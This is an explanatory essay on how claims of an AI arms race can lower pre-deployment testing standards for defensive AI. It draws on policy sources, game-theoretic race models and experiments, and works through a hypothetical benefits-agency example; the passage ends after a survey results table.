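# How arms-race framing shapes safety standards for defensive AI deployment

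## What do arms-race framing, defensive AI and pre-deployment testing mean?

Arms-race framing presents a decision as a contest with an adversary in which delay means losing, whether or not such a contest exists. People have used it about ballistic missiles, anti-satellite weapons, hacking and artificial intelligence. Defensive AI means automated systems that detect, block or repair harm done by an adversary. Because these systems have an adversary by definition, the framing comes easily to their backers. It puts pressure on pre-deployment testing, which checks whether a system works and is safe before it acts on real people or real targets. A system's testing standard is the evidence required before anyone may use it, and can come from law, policy or a developer's own rules.

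Suppose attackers probe a government benefits agency's network every day. A vendor offers the agency a tool that learns what normal activity looks like and locks any account that departs from the pattern. The agency's engineers want to test it for three months. The vendor replies that attackers already use AI and get better every month, so three months of testing will leave the agency three months behind. The tool is defensive AI, the three-month trial is pre-deployment testing, and the vendor's reply is arms-race framing. The vendor may be right, but nobody can tell from the wording of the reply.

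### A race and the claim of a race

In an arms race, rivals build up their forces in response to each other, but a single speaker can claim that a race exists. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) compares popular talk of an AI arms race with a definition that the scholar Michael Wallace published in 1979. Wallace reserved the term for nations whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not domestic politics. The rivals must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign policies. Wallace put normal spending growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes 20 or 25 percent.

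Scharre granted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about comparable, closely linked rivals, but they did not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. That figure is a share of the budget, while Wallace's threshold is a growth rate, but the conclusion still holds because tripling AI spending in one year would have increased the Pentagon's total budget by only about 1.4 percent.

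The answer depends on which spending one counts. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, gives a narrower figure, the Pentagon's AI budget request, which rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year. Scharre's second objection was that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. Scharre preferred to call the competition that does exist a "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure.

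Scharre thought the danger was real, because militaries that merely believe they are in a race may field systems before they have finished testing them. Scharre therefore advised governments to stop announcing an AI arms race, since rivals who hear the announcement may cut their own tests. To show the harm that skipping tests can do, Scharre used the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Government investigators found that "schedule pressures" had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. The same condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The case is weak evidence about race rhetoric, though, because the programme manager blamed a funding deadline and no rival was involved.

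The distinction between a race and talk of a race goes back at least to *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which considered the risks of both, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepted that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy by companies and states. Still, either can affect testing without the other. A developer may skip tests because a competitor is about to release a product, even if nobody at the company mentions a race. An agency with no competitor may skip them because a speech about a race impressed its director.

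Later writers have mostly agreed that arms-race talk can do harm by itself. According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a race makes technical precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". Chatham House (2023) was less worried about such language in strategy documents than about implementation, when states might sidestep ethical rules if an advantage seemed urgent enough. Contributors to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) warn that the framing can bring about the contest it describes, even if the description was inaccurate at first. Whether the United States and China are really in a race remains in dispute. These warnings are reasoned predictions about how people respond to rhetoric, and only actual cases can show whether anyone shortened a test because of it.

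### Three claims in one

The vendor's reply claims that attackers are ahead or gaining, that delay is harmful, and that testing causes the delay. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Intelligence about whether an adversary is ahead can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) recounts that an official estimate in 1961 found four Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones. Software is probably harder to count than missiles. The essay cites the work of the AI expert Missy Cummings, who has argued that a state can fake progress in AI fairly easily and that others may then spend heavily on chasing abilities nobody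 has.

Delaying a defence to test it can be harmful even when the adversary is far behind, because a mediocre attacker still does damage every day. For the benefits agency, the harm from delay is roughly the number of successful attacks during the three months of testing multiplied by the share that the tool would have stopped. Suppose there are ten break-ins a month and the tool would stop four in ten. Waiting then allows twelve break-ins that the tool would have prevented. If the tool would stop none, waiting does no harm and spares claimants many wrongly locked accounts. The agency doesn't know which kind of tool it has until it runs the test, so a vendor who puts a figure on the harm from delay is assuming the test's result.

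The claim that testing causes the delay often gets the least scrutiny. In April 2025 a statement from the White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, on a "widening gap" in federal agencies' adoption of AI. He blamed this largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Neither of these is testing, and dropping a test would not recover a year spent on a contract. The F-35 fighter, another of Scharre's examples, went into production before its first test flight, a decision that the Pentagon's top acquisition official later called "acquisition malpractice". The aircraft still took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment.

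Campaigners can use arms-race framing without spelling out most of the argument. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to run safety tests on powerful models before releasing them. Transformer reports that a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Readers of that slogan learn who the adversary is, but they have to work out for themselves how long the tests would take and what harm the delay would do.

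In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor, criticises the national version of the argument on similar grounds. For a country to gain by giving up oversight, moving faster must produce a lasting lead, oversight must slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first must add more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri finds all three assumptions weak. The first is less of a problem for defenders, who can benefit without a lasting lead. For example, a bank that blocks a new kind of fraud in March has gained something even if every fraudster has adapted by June.

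In security studies, threat inflation means making a claim about an adversary that goes well beyond the evidence available at the time. A fear can therefore turn out to be wrong without having been inflated. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared a German one, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists nevertheless holds that they were right to press ahead, given the limited intelligence available to them. The missile gap looks more like threat inflation, because the Army and Navy had dissented and their views were sidelined.

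Securitisation means treating an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures outside normal rules seem justified. The idea comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, and *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) applies it to AI policy. Even though the threat may be real, securitisation changes how people regard ordinary rules, and a test that nobody would question for payroll software starts to look optional. Fear of an adversary who also has the technology can lead to fewer tests, but fear of the technology itself can lead to more. Guo and Zhang mapped how terms cluster in official AI documents from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. In the European texts, which treat AI itself as a possible danger to rights, the procedural term with the most influential connections was "conformity assessment",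 the check that a product must pass before it goes on sale.

### What is different about defence

Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, compares defensive AI to an immune system. Developers train a model on large amounts of normal activity and known attack patterns, and the model flags departures from the norm and tries to contain them. Banks already use such models to stop fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and email providers use them against phishing. Nouri would extend them to power grids, where a model could detect abnormal voltages before equipment fails, and to DNA synthesis, where it could compare each order with a database of pathogen fragments and halt production on a match.

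When one of these systems makes a mistake, it often harms the people it is there to protect. A false positive is an innocent person, file or aircraft that a defensive system marks as hostile. At the benefits agency, a false positive can leave a claimant without rent money. In a laboratory it can stop a harmless order from arriving, and in air defence it can make a friendly crew a target. These mistakes are easy to overlook in advance because the systems are meant to protect people. An official who would insist on a long trial for an attack drone may see little to worry about in a filter.

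The technology used for defence can also help attackers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which AI systems automatically found and patched software flaws. An attacker could use the flaws such a system finds to break in. A defensive model embedded in a power grid and taking in its operating data is a target worth capturing, so Nouri wants such models hardened against tampering.

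There is also a good argument for deploying defences quickly. Attackers change their methods, so test results go out of date, and a defence that was excellent when tested may be ordinary by the time it is approved. Nouri writes that the race between attackers and defenders "will never end". Nouri also calls for a public-private coalition to "rigorously test and validate these tools", arguing that organisations want to know a defensive system will protect them before they install it. If that is right, testing helps defences spread, and untested ones may go unused.

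### Kinds of test, and ways around them

A laboratory test checks a system against its technical specification. The agency's engineers might replay recorded attacks mixed with ordinary traffic and count how many attacks the tool catches, how many it misses and how many people it wrongly flags. But the attacks are old, and everyone taking part is an expert. Operational testing means testing by typical users in realistic conditions. These would include the night shift, ageing computers, claimants who log in from a borrowed phone, and colleagues who play an attacker and change tactics when the tool blocks them. A tool can do well in the laboratory and fail in operational testing. Scharre asks for rigorous tests under realistic operational conditions before militaries deploy AI.

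An agency usually has options between three months of testing and none. In a staged rollout, the agency releases the tool to a small group first, expands to larger groups if nothing fails, and keeps a way to reverse the release. It could start with one office, or let the tool raise alarms for a month without being able to lock anyone out. This provides some protection sooner, but the first group may encounter errors that a longer test would have caught.

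A waiver is official permission to skip a requirement. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to US federal agencies, shows how one works. Its testing rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A tool that shuts claimants out of benefits would probably qualify. The agency would have to run pre-deployment tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the tool would also have to review the assessment of its likely effects. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the agency must test the tool another way, such as by sending it queries and studying the answers.

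An agency can do less than the memorandum normally requires in two ways. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply those practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. The chief AI officer may also waive a requirement if they find in writing that meeting it would raise the overall risk or "would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate that decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to the budget office within 30 days. The agency must normally publish a summary with its reasons. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its rules on high-impact AI, so its testing rules do not apply in some of the places where talk of adversaries is most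 common.

The vendor's argument would enter the official record under the phrase "unacceptable impediment." An officer who believes that attackers are pulling ahead can cite that belief to justify the waiver, but must write down the reasoning, which other people can then check.

### Four questions for each case

Paper of that kind survives from some historical cases and is missing from others. The same questions apply to all of them:

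1. What did people claim about the adversary, and who claimed it? A vendor, an agency that wants a larger budget and an intelligence analyst know different things and stand to gain different things.
2. Which tests did officials or developers cut, shorten or waive? The comparison is with the testing standard that would otherwise have applied, since a system that never faced a requirement has not lost one.
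3. What followed? The answer may be a crash, a run of false positives, an attack that the defence stopped in time, or nothing that anyone recorded.
4. What else could explain the cut? Money and deadlines are the usual candidates, as with the Osprey. Domestic politics is another: in the Bennett School of Public Policy collection, the war historian Lawrence Freedman shows how pressures at home can drive states into competitions as much as real geopolitical need does.

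## How can a claim of falling behind lower a testing standard?

When an agency tests a defensive tool before using it, the tool is less likely to fail, but the adversary can make gains during the delay. A claim that the adversary is pulling ahead makes the delay seem more harmful. An official who honestly weighs that harm against the risk of failure may then cut testing without caring any less about safety.

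### One defender's calculation

Suppose the benefits agency's test takes T weeks. Attackers do L of damage each week, and the tool would stop a share e of it, so waiting costs L × e × T. A harmful failure, such as locking thousands of genuine claimants out of their accounts, costs H. The chance of that failure is p if the agency releases the tool untested, and q if it tests the tool and fixes what it finds. Testing saves (p − q) × H on average, so the agency should test when:

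(p − q) × H > L × e × T

In an invented example, attackers steal $2 million a week, and the tool would stop half of that. Testing takes 12 weeks and cuts the chance of a $100 million failure from 20 percent to 5 percent. The delay costs $12 million, but testing reduces the expected loss from failure by $15 million, so the agency should test.

Now the vendor tells the agency that attackers are taking $5 million a week. Delay then seems to cost $30 million, twice what testing saves, so the agency drops the test even though nobody has learned anything new about the tool. The agency would drop the test for any figure above $2.5 million a week, so an overstatement of more than 25 percent is enough to change its decision.

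Exaggeration changes decisions most easily when the true figures are already near the threshold, but a wrong decision there costs little on average, in this case $3 million. More expensive mistakes require bigger exaggerations. If a failure would cost $1 billion, dropping the test would cost the agency $138 million on average, but the vendor would have to claim losses above $25 million a week, more than twelve times the true figure, to change the decision. Even when the average cost is only $3 million, the agency has accepted a one-in-five chance of a $100 million failure that the test would have reduced to one in twenty.

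A vendor can persuade the agency to skip testing without misstating current losses, for example by saying that attackers get better every month, which implies that losses will grow. If losses start at $2 million and grow by 5 percent a week, waiting 12 weeks costs about $15.9 million, slightly more than testing saves. The vendor can also overstate the tool's effectiveness, because skipping the test looks better once the agency believes the tool would stop more than 62.5 percent of losses. The agency can also make the mistake without the vendor's influence. Most of the harm falls on claimants, and if the agency counts its own repair bill but leaves out a little over a fifth of the total harm, H drops below $80 million and the test no longer seems worth its cost.

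The vendor's $5 million estimate of fraud might be right. If so, the agency should prefer immediate release to a 12-week test, and the estimate has helped it decide. But an inflated estimate would affect the calculation in the same way, so the agency has to check where the number came from.

### Shorter tests and smaller releases

The same calculation works for the options in between. Suppose the first four weeks of testing find most of the faults and cut the chance of failure to 9 percent. Suppose also, generously, that three weeks of live use by a tenth of claimants would reveal as much as the full 12-week test. The table adds the expected cost of failure to the losses the tool would have prevented during the wait.

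| Option | Cost if attackers take $2m a week | Cost if attackers take $5m a week |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | $20m | $20m |
| Test for 12 weeks, then release | $17m | $35m |
| Test for 4 weeks, then release | $13m | $19m |
| Release to a tenth for 3 weeks, then to everyone | $9.7m | $13.8m |

The four-week test does better than immediate release in both columns, though only narrowly in the second. If the agency considers only the full test or none, it skips testing in response to the vendor's claim, but if it can also choose the length, it still tests for four weeks, which was already the better plan.

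The staged rollout does best here, largely because the agency can learn from mistakes before they can affect most claimants. This requires failures to show up quickly and be reversible. If attackers need six months to learn how to mislead the tool, three weeks of live use won't reveal the problem. Releasing the tool to a tenth of claimants doesn't by itself change whether a 12-week test beforehand would be worthwhile, because it cuts the possible harm and the protection by the same proportion.

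### Adding a rival who responds

We have assumed so far that attackers do the same damage whatever the agency decides about testing. That's reasonable for thieves, who have no testing programme to cut, but less so for a competing vendor or a rival state building its own missile defence. If one side shortens its testing, the other may have a reason to do the same, and both may end up with less safety than they would have chosen under a binding agreement.

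Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this into a simple mathematical model. It describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they wrote that it can also apply to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

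The winner of a successful race gets a payoff of 1. The losers' payoff depends on "enmity", a measure of how much the teams mind losing to each other. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) give the example of 0.4, at which a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

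When there are two teams and each knows the other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, so it would succeed about 5 percent of the time, for an expected payoff of about 0.05. If it lets the leader win, it has a 25 percent chance of a payoff of 0.2, which is also worth 0.05, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could have won with a safety level just under 0.3, which would be worth much more to it than losing. The leader anticipates this and lowers its own safety to remove the laggard's incentive to overtake.

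Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams' information is true, but a team would apply the same formula to a false belief. A leader with a true lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8 would choose a safety level of 0.5. If alarmed advisers persuade it that the lead is only 0.2, it will choose 0.25, and the chance of disaster will rise from 50 to 75 percent. Arms-race framing can also lower the standard when everyone agrees on who is ahead and by how much, because it can raise the enmity by making a rival's success sound like a catastrophe. A team with a lead of 0.4 would choose complete safety at an enmity of 0.4, but a safety level of only 0.5 at an enmity of 0.8.

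Enmity can also be lowered by a "windfall clause", which Bova and colleagues added to the model. It commits the winner to giving part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and losers consider the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety then rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

### Does it help to know how strong the rival is?

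Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know everyone's capabilities, teams that know only their own, and teams that know no one's. The risk of disaster was lowest when teams knew no one's capabilities, including their own. For two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1.5 and an enmity of 1, the paper's formulas give a 25 percent chance of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, 50 percent when each knows only its own, and about 52 percent when each knows both.

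At an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, 33 percent when they know only their own, and about 30 percent when they know everyone's. Learning about rivals now helps slightly. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it guesses that others are probably stronger, while one that knows everyone's takes risks if someone is close behind.

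In this model the higher score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and the chance of winning depends on both the difference in their performance and how "decisive" the race is. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and more than 99 percent at 50.

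Revealing capabilities can then make a race safer or more dangerous. If the states discover that they are far apart, the laggard has little reason to take risks and the leader has little reason to fear it. If they discover that they are close, they may cut safety drastically to get in front. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. In a case they plotted, with an enmity of 0.9, open information was safer than private information up to a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous beyond it. In a less decisive race, luck matters more and a small cut in safety only slightly improves the chance of winning, so close rivals who can see each other have less reason to make it.

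Arms-race framing equates delay with losing, which implies that the race is very decisive. This is doubtful for many defensive tools, since a defender can benefit without a lasting lead. If a bank's managers still believe that second place is worthless, then, judging by the model, they will give up more safety than the real stakes justify.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. They argue that the boast backfired. Without proof of a large Soviet lead, the United States had no reason to give up, but believing it was behind gave it a reason to take risks and build quickly.

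The case supports only part of the argument. The United States had built more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, four years after a new estimate corrected the mistake, so the mistake can't explain most of the build-up. The case is also about how many missiles the country built, so it is weak evidence of whether anyone tested them less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the atomic bomb bears more directly on safety. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. Washington increased its spending enormously, and the project later went ahead with the first test explosion even though some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.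 Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to growing decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain much of the secrecy and spending without their model.

### When the side that is behind cuts corners

In the models discussed so far, a state or team chooses its safety level once, but real defenders can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models two rivals that decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or keep learning about it. Each rival has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level between periods. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. At the top level of knowledge, deployment is completely safe.

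The side that is behind, the laggard, cuts corners if it strongly minds losing and its less advanced technology has a decent chance of working. If enmity is only moderate or the weaker technology is nearly useless, the laggard waits. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and runners who are level won't risk being caught cheating. A runner who is slightly behind is the most tempted, because they could still win by taking a short cut.

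Helping a dangerous laggard catch up can therefore make everyone safer. In one example, a side that deploys at the limit of its knowledge has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a side that holds back by one level has a 1 percent chance. The laggard has to deploy at its limit to have any hope of winning. Once it has caught up, it can deploy something just as powerful at the lower risk. When enmity is moderate, helping it catch up has the opposite effect, because it is then tempted to deploy when it would otherwise have waited.

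A vendor may tell an agency that it is falling behind, that losing would be intolerable and that the vendor's tool could close the gap. This would put the agency in almost exactly the position of the laggard who cuts corners in the model. The message has to be alarming but not hopeless, because an agency that believed it had already lost would have no reason to hurry. We can't tell from the model whether people who hear such a message behave this way, but a laboratory experiment has put people in a similar race.

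Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology somewhat safer can increase the overall danger. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, neither side deploys its most powerful version if deploying it carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster, but both always deploy it if the chance is below about 17 percent. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make the race more dangerous, because both sides would begin deploying that version. Further reductions in risk would reduce the danger.

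Most of these models assume that a disaster hurts both sides, but a faulty defensive tool rarely does. Stafford and colleagues checked a version in which only the deploying side suffers, and their main results held. They mention the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil.

### Hidden progress and slow news

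Several economic models from 2026 address whether rivals can slow down together. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop a technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate that neither firm controls. While the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

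Whether firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, a firm will hold back even if its rival never does, and Fudenberg and Koh find that "pacing", in which development keeps step with safety, is an equilibrium while unconditional racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and with the same facts, each firm does what it expects the other to do. In one example, where safety knowledge improves at half the firms' top speed, this middle range runs from a danger of 0.5 to 1.0 on the model's scale.

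Talk of a race could do the most damage in the middle range, although this is an inference from the model, not one of its results. Persuading each of two firms that the other will never slow down could move them from pacing to racing, even if all their other beliefs were accurate.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's technology only when it is deployed, after a delay. A firm that secretly speeds up during the delay builds a lead that its rival can't easily erase. If safety improves at half of top speed, a six-month delay allows a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. At middle levels of danger, firms keep pacing themselves only if the delay is short enough, so they could benefit from letting an outside evaluator report on their unreleased systems. At low levels of danger, such reports wouldn't help because the firms would race anyway.

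In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops developing a technology cannot start again. Both firms develop at the same speed until they stop, and the risk comes from further development, so a firm that stops can keep earning money from what it has already built. There is a limit to how far the firms will go if each immediately sees when the other stops, but if they learn this too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. In the paper's worked example, this equilibrium requires an average delay more than 15 times as long as the average time to disaster if the firms kept going.

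Distrust is more dangerous than slow news in this example. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects the other of being a "crazy" type that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster news can even make things worse over some range, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going until it finds out. When each firm gives the other about an 8 percent chance of being rational, they can still agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time. That agreement collapses when the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units. A firm benefits from stopping first only when the delay is shorter still.

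### Warnings that reach a rival

A company that finds a dangerous capability in its own AI may want to warn the people who must defend against it, but competitors also learn from the warning that the company has made progress. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) uses the example of Anthropic, which announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

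In Ding's model, a laboratory may find verifiable evidence of a danger. If it publishes a warning, defenders can reduce the risk of an accident, but a rival laboratory may take the warning as evidence of progress and speed up its research. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Because the rival knows this, it treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress than it would if every laboratory had to report.

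Rewarding laboratories for publishing warnings can increase the chance of an accident. In Ding's numerical example, a moderate reward leads 18 percent of advanced laboratories and 28 percent of less advanced ones to report evidence of danger when they have it. The rival speeds up after about 61 percent of warnings, but the chance of an accident still falls slightly overall. With a larger reward, laboratories publish more warnings, the rival speeds up after all of them, and the chance of an accident rises. If a laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings always reduce the risk, because it wouldn't publish them otherwise.

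Adding a confidential channel to defenders lowers accident risk considerably. When Ding added one to the example with the moderate reward, the rival sped up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk became more than six times as large, even though the confidential channel reached fewer defenders.

### What the models leave out

Every warning in Ding's model is true, because the laboratory has to provide evidence. The other models treat beliefs about rivals as information that people have or lack, and nobody in them gains from spreading a false belief. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* may suspect each other of being crazy, but the model includes no lobbyist encouraging that suspicion. The models can therefore show what an official who believes a rival is ahead might do, but not whether a speech or a sales pitch would create that belief. Their numbers are illustrative,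 and none is an estimate of how much an actual race has reduced testing.

Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. assume that reducing safety makes a competitor faster, but it doesn't when procurement is the real cause of the delay. The models also mostly leave out the losses from delay, which were half of the benefits agency's calculation. A firm that pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's models keeps earning profits from its existing technology, while a defender that pauses may be losing money to attackers every week.

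Ding separates defenders from the rival who is racing, but most of the models don't distinguish defensive from offensive tools, and the difference could matter a great deal. If two hospitals are both installing software to block ransomware, neither loses anything when the other succeeds. Their enmity is close to zero, so in Armstrong and colleagues' model they would both choose complete safety. A claim that attackers are pulling ahead could still persuade either hospital to skip its tests by making delay seem more harmful, regardless of the other hospital's progress. With missile defence, enmity may be high even though both sides are building something defensive, because one country's shield weakens its rival's ability to retaliate.

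## Do people accept more risk when they believe they are behind?

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a competitor that is slightly behind has the most reason to cut corners. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people into a similar race and paid them according to how well they did.

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research, and matched them in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Both players could see the score and each other's previous choices.

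Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Unsafe moves also earned more in each round. If both players chose Unsafe, they each got 2 points, compared with 1 if both chose Safe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6.

A player who chose Unsafe and then won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings.

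In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they would average 61 points in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. But a player could beat a rival who always chose Safe by choosing Unsafe just once, which would raise the player's average to about 99 points even in the 90 percent group.

### What the players did

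Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses before collecting any data. They predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also predicted that a player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of six gambles, would be related to how often the player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time.

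The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after people did not play as the original model had predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a statistically significant difference. The difference in risk may not be the only reason, because they also played months after the others and 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

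The paper's main findings come from a search for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest pattern is that players tended to follow their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third in one of the two most detailed models. But when a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the same model estimated that players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. In simpler models, which don't separate these situations, being ahead is also associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but the association isn't statistically significant.

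These findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their planned tests had failed. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. At that threshold, ten independent comparisons have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" result even when there are no real effects. A preregistered prediction is more convincing because researchers can't pick it after seeing the results.

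The result for race position also depends on whether the analysis accounts for each player's first move, which is the only difference between the two most detailed models. The result just passes the 5 percent threshold with the first move included (p = 0.048) but not without it (p = 0.113). The preregistered regression also allows for differences between pairs. Its estimates for race position and the rival's last move are in the same direction, but both narrowly miss the threshold, so the paper's title is stronger than its evidence.

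Even if players who believed they were behind did take more risks, the reason may be the game's rules rather than fear. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could play Unsafe at little risk and collect the higher payments. A benefits agency that is behind its attackers doesn't have this protection, because a faulty tool will lock out claimants whether or not the agency catches up.

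The experiment also can't separate the effect of being in a race from the effect of hearing talk of one. Every player had a real rival and could see the true score. Fernández Domingos and Han never varied the rivalry or exaggerated a rival's lead.

### Telling people about a race

An earlier survey experiment did vary what people heard. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm YouGov carried out in June 2018. Everyone read that "leading analysts" believed an AI arms race was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in autonomous weapons, surveillance and other systems. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly divided the respondents into four groups of about 500:

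- The control group read nothing more.
- The nationalism group read that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more to stay ahead of China. The text quoted a leaked memo from a National Security Council official, which compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risks group read that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they did not fully understand, which could cause catastrophic accidents. The text quoted Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
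- The common-humanity group read the same warning about accidents, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be a disaster for civilisation but also thought that people could use it for good.

All four groups then responded to two statements. One called for more investment in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other called for cooperation with China, for example on common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some advantages. The table shows the share who agreed strongly or somewhat.

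| Group | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalism | 48% | 46% |
| War risks | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

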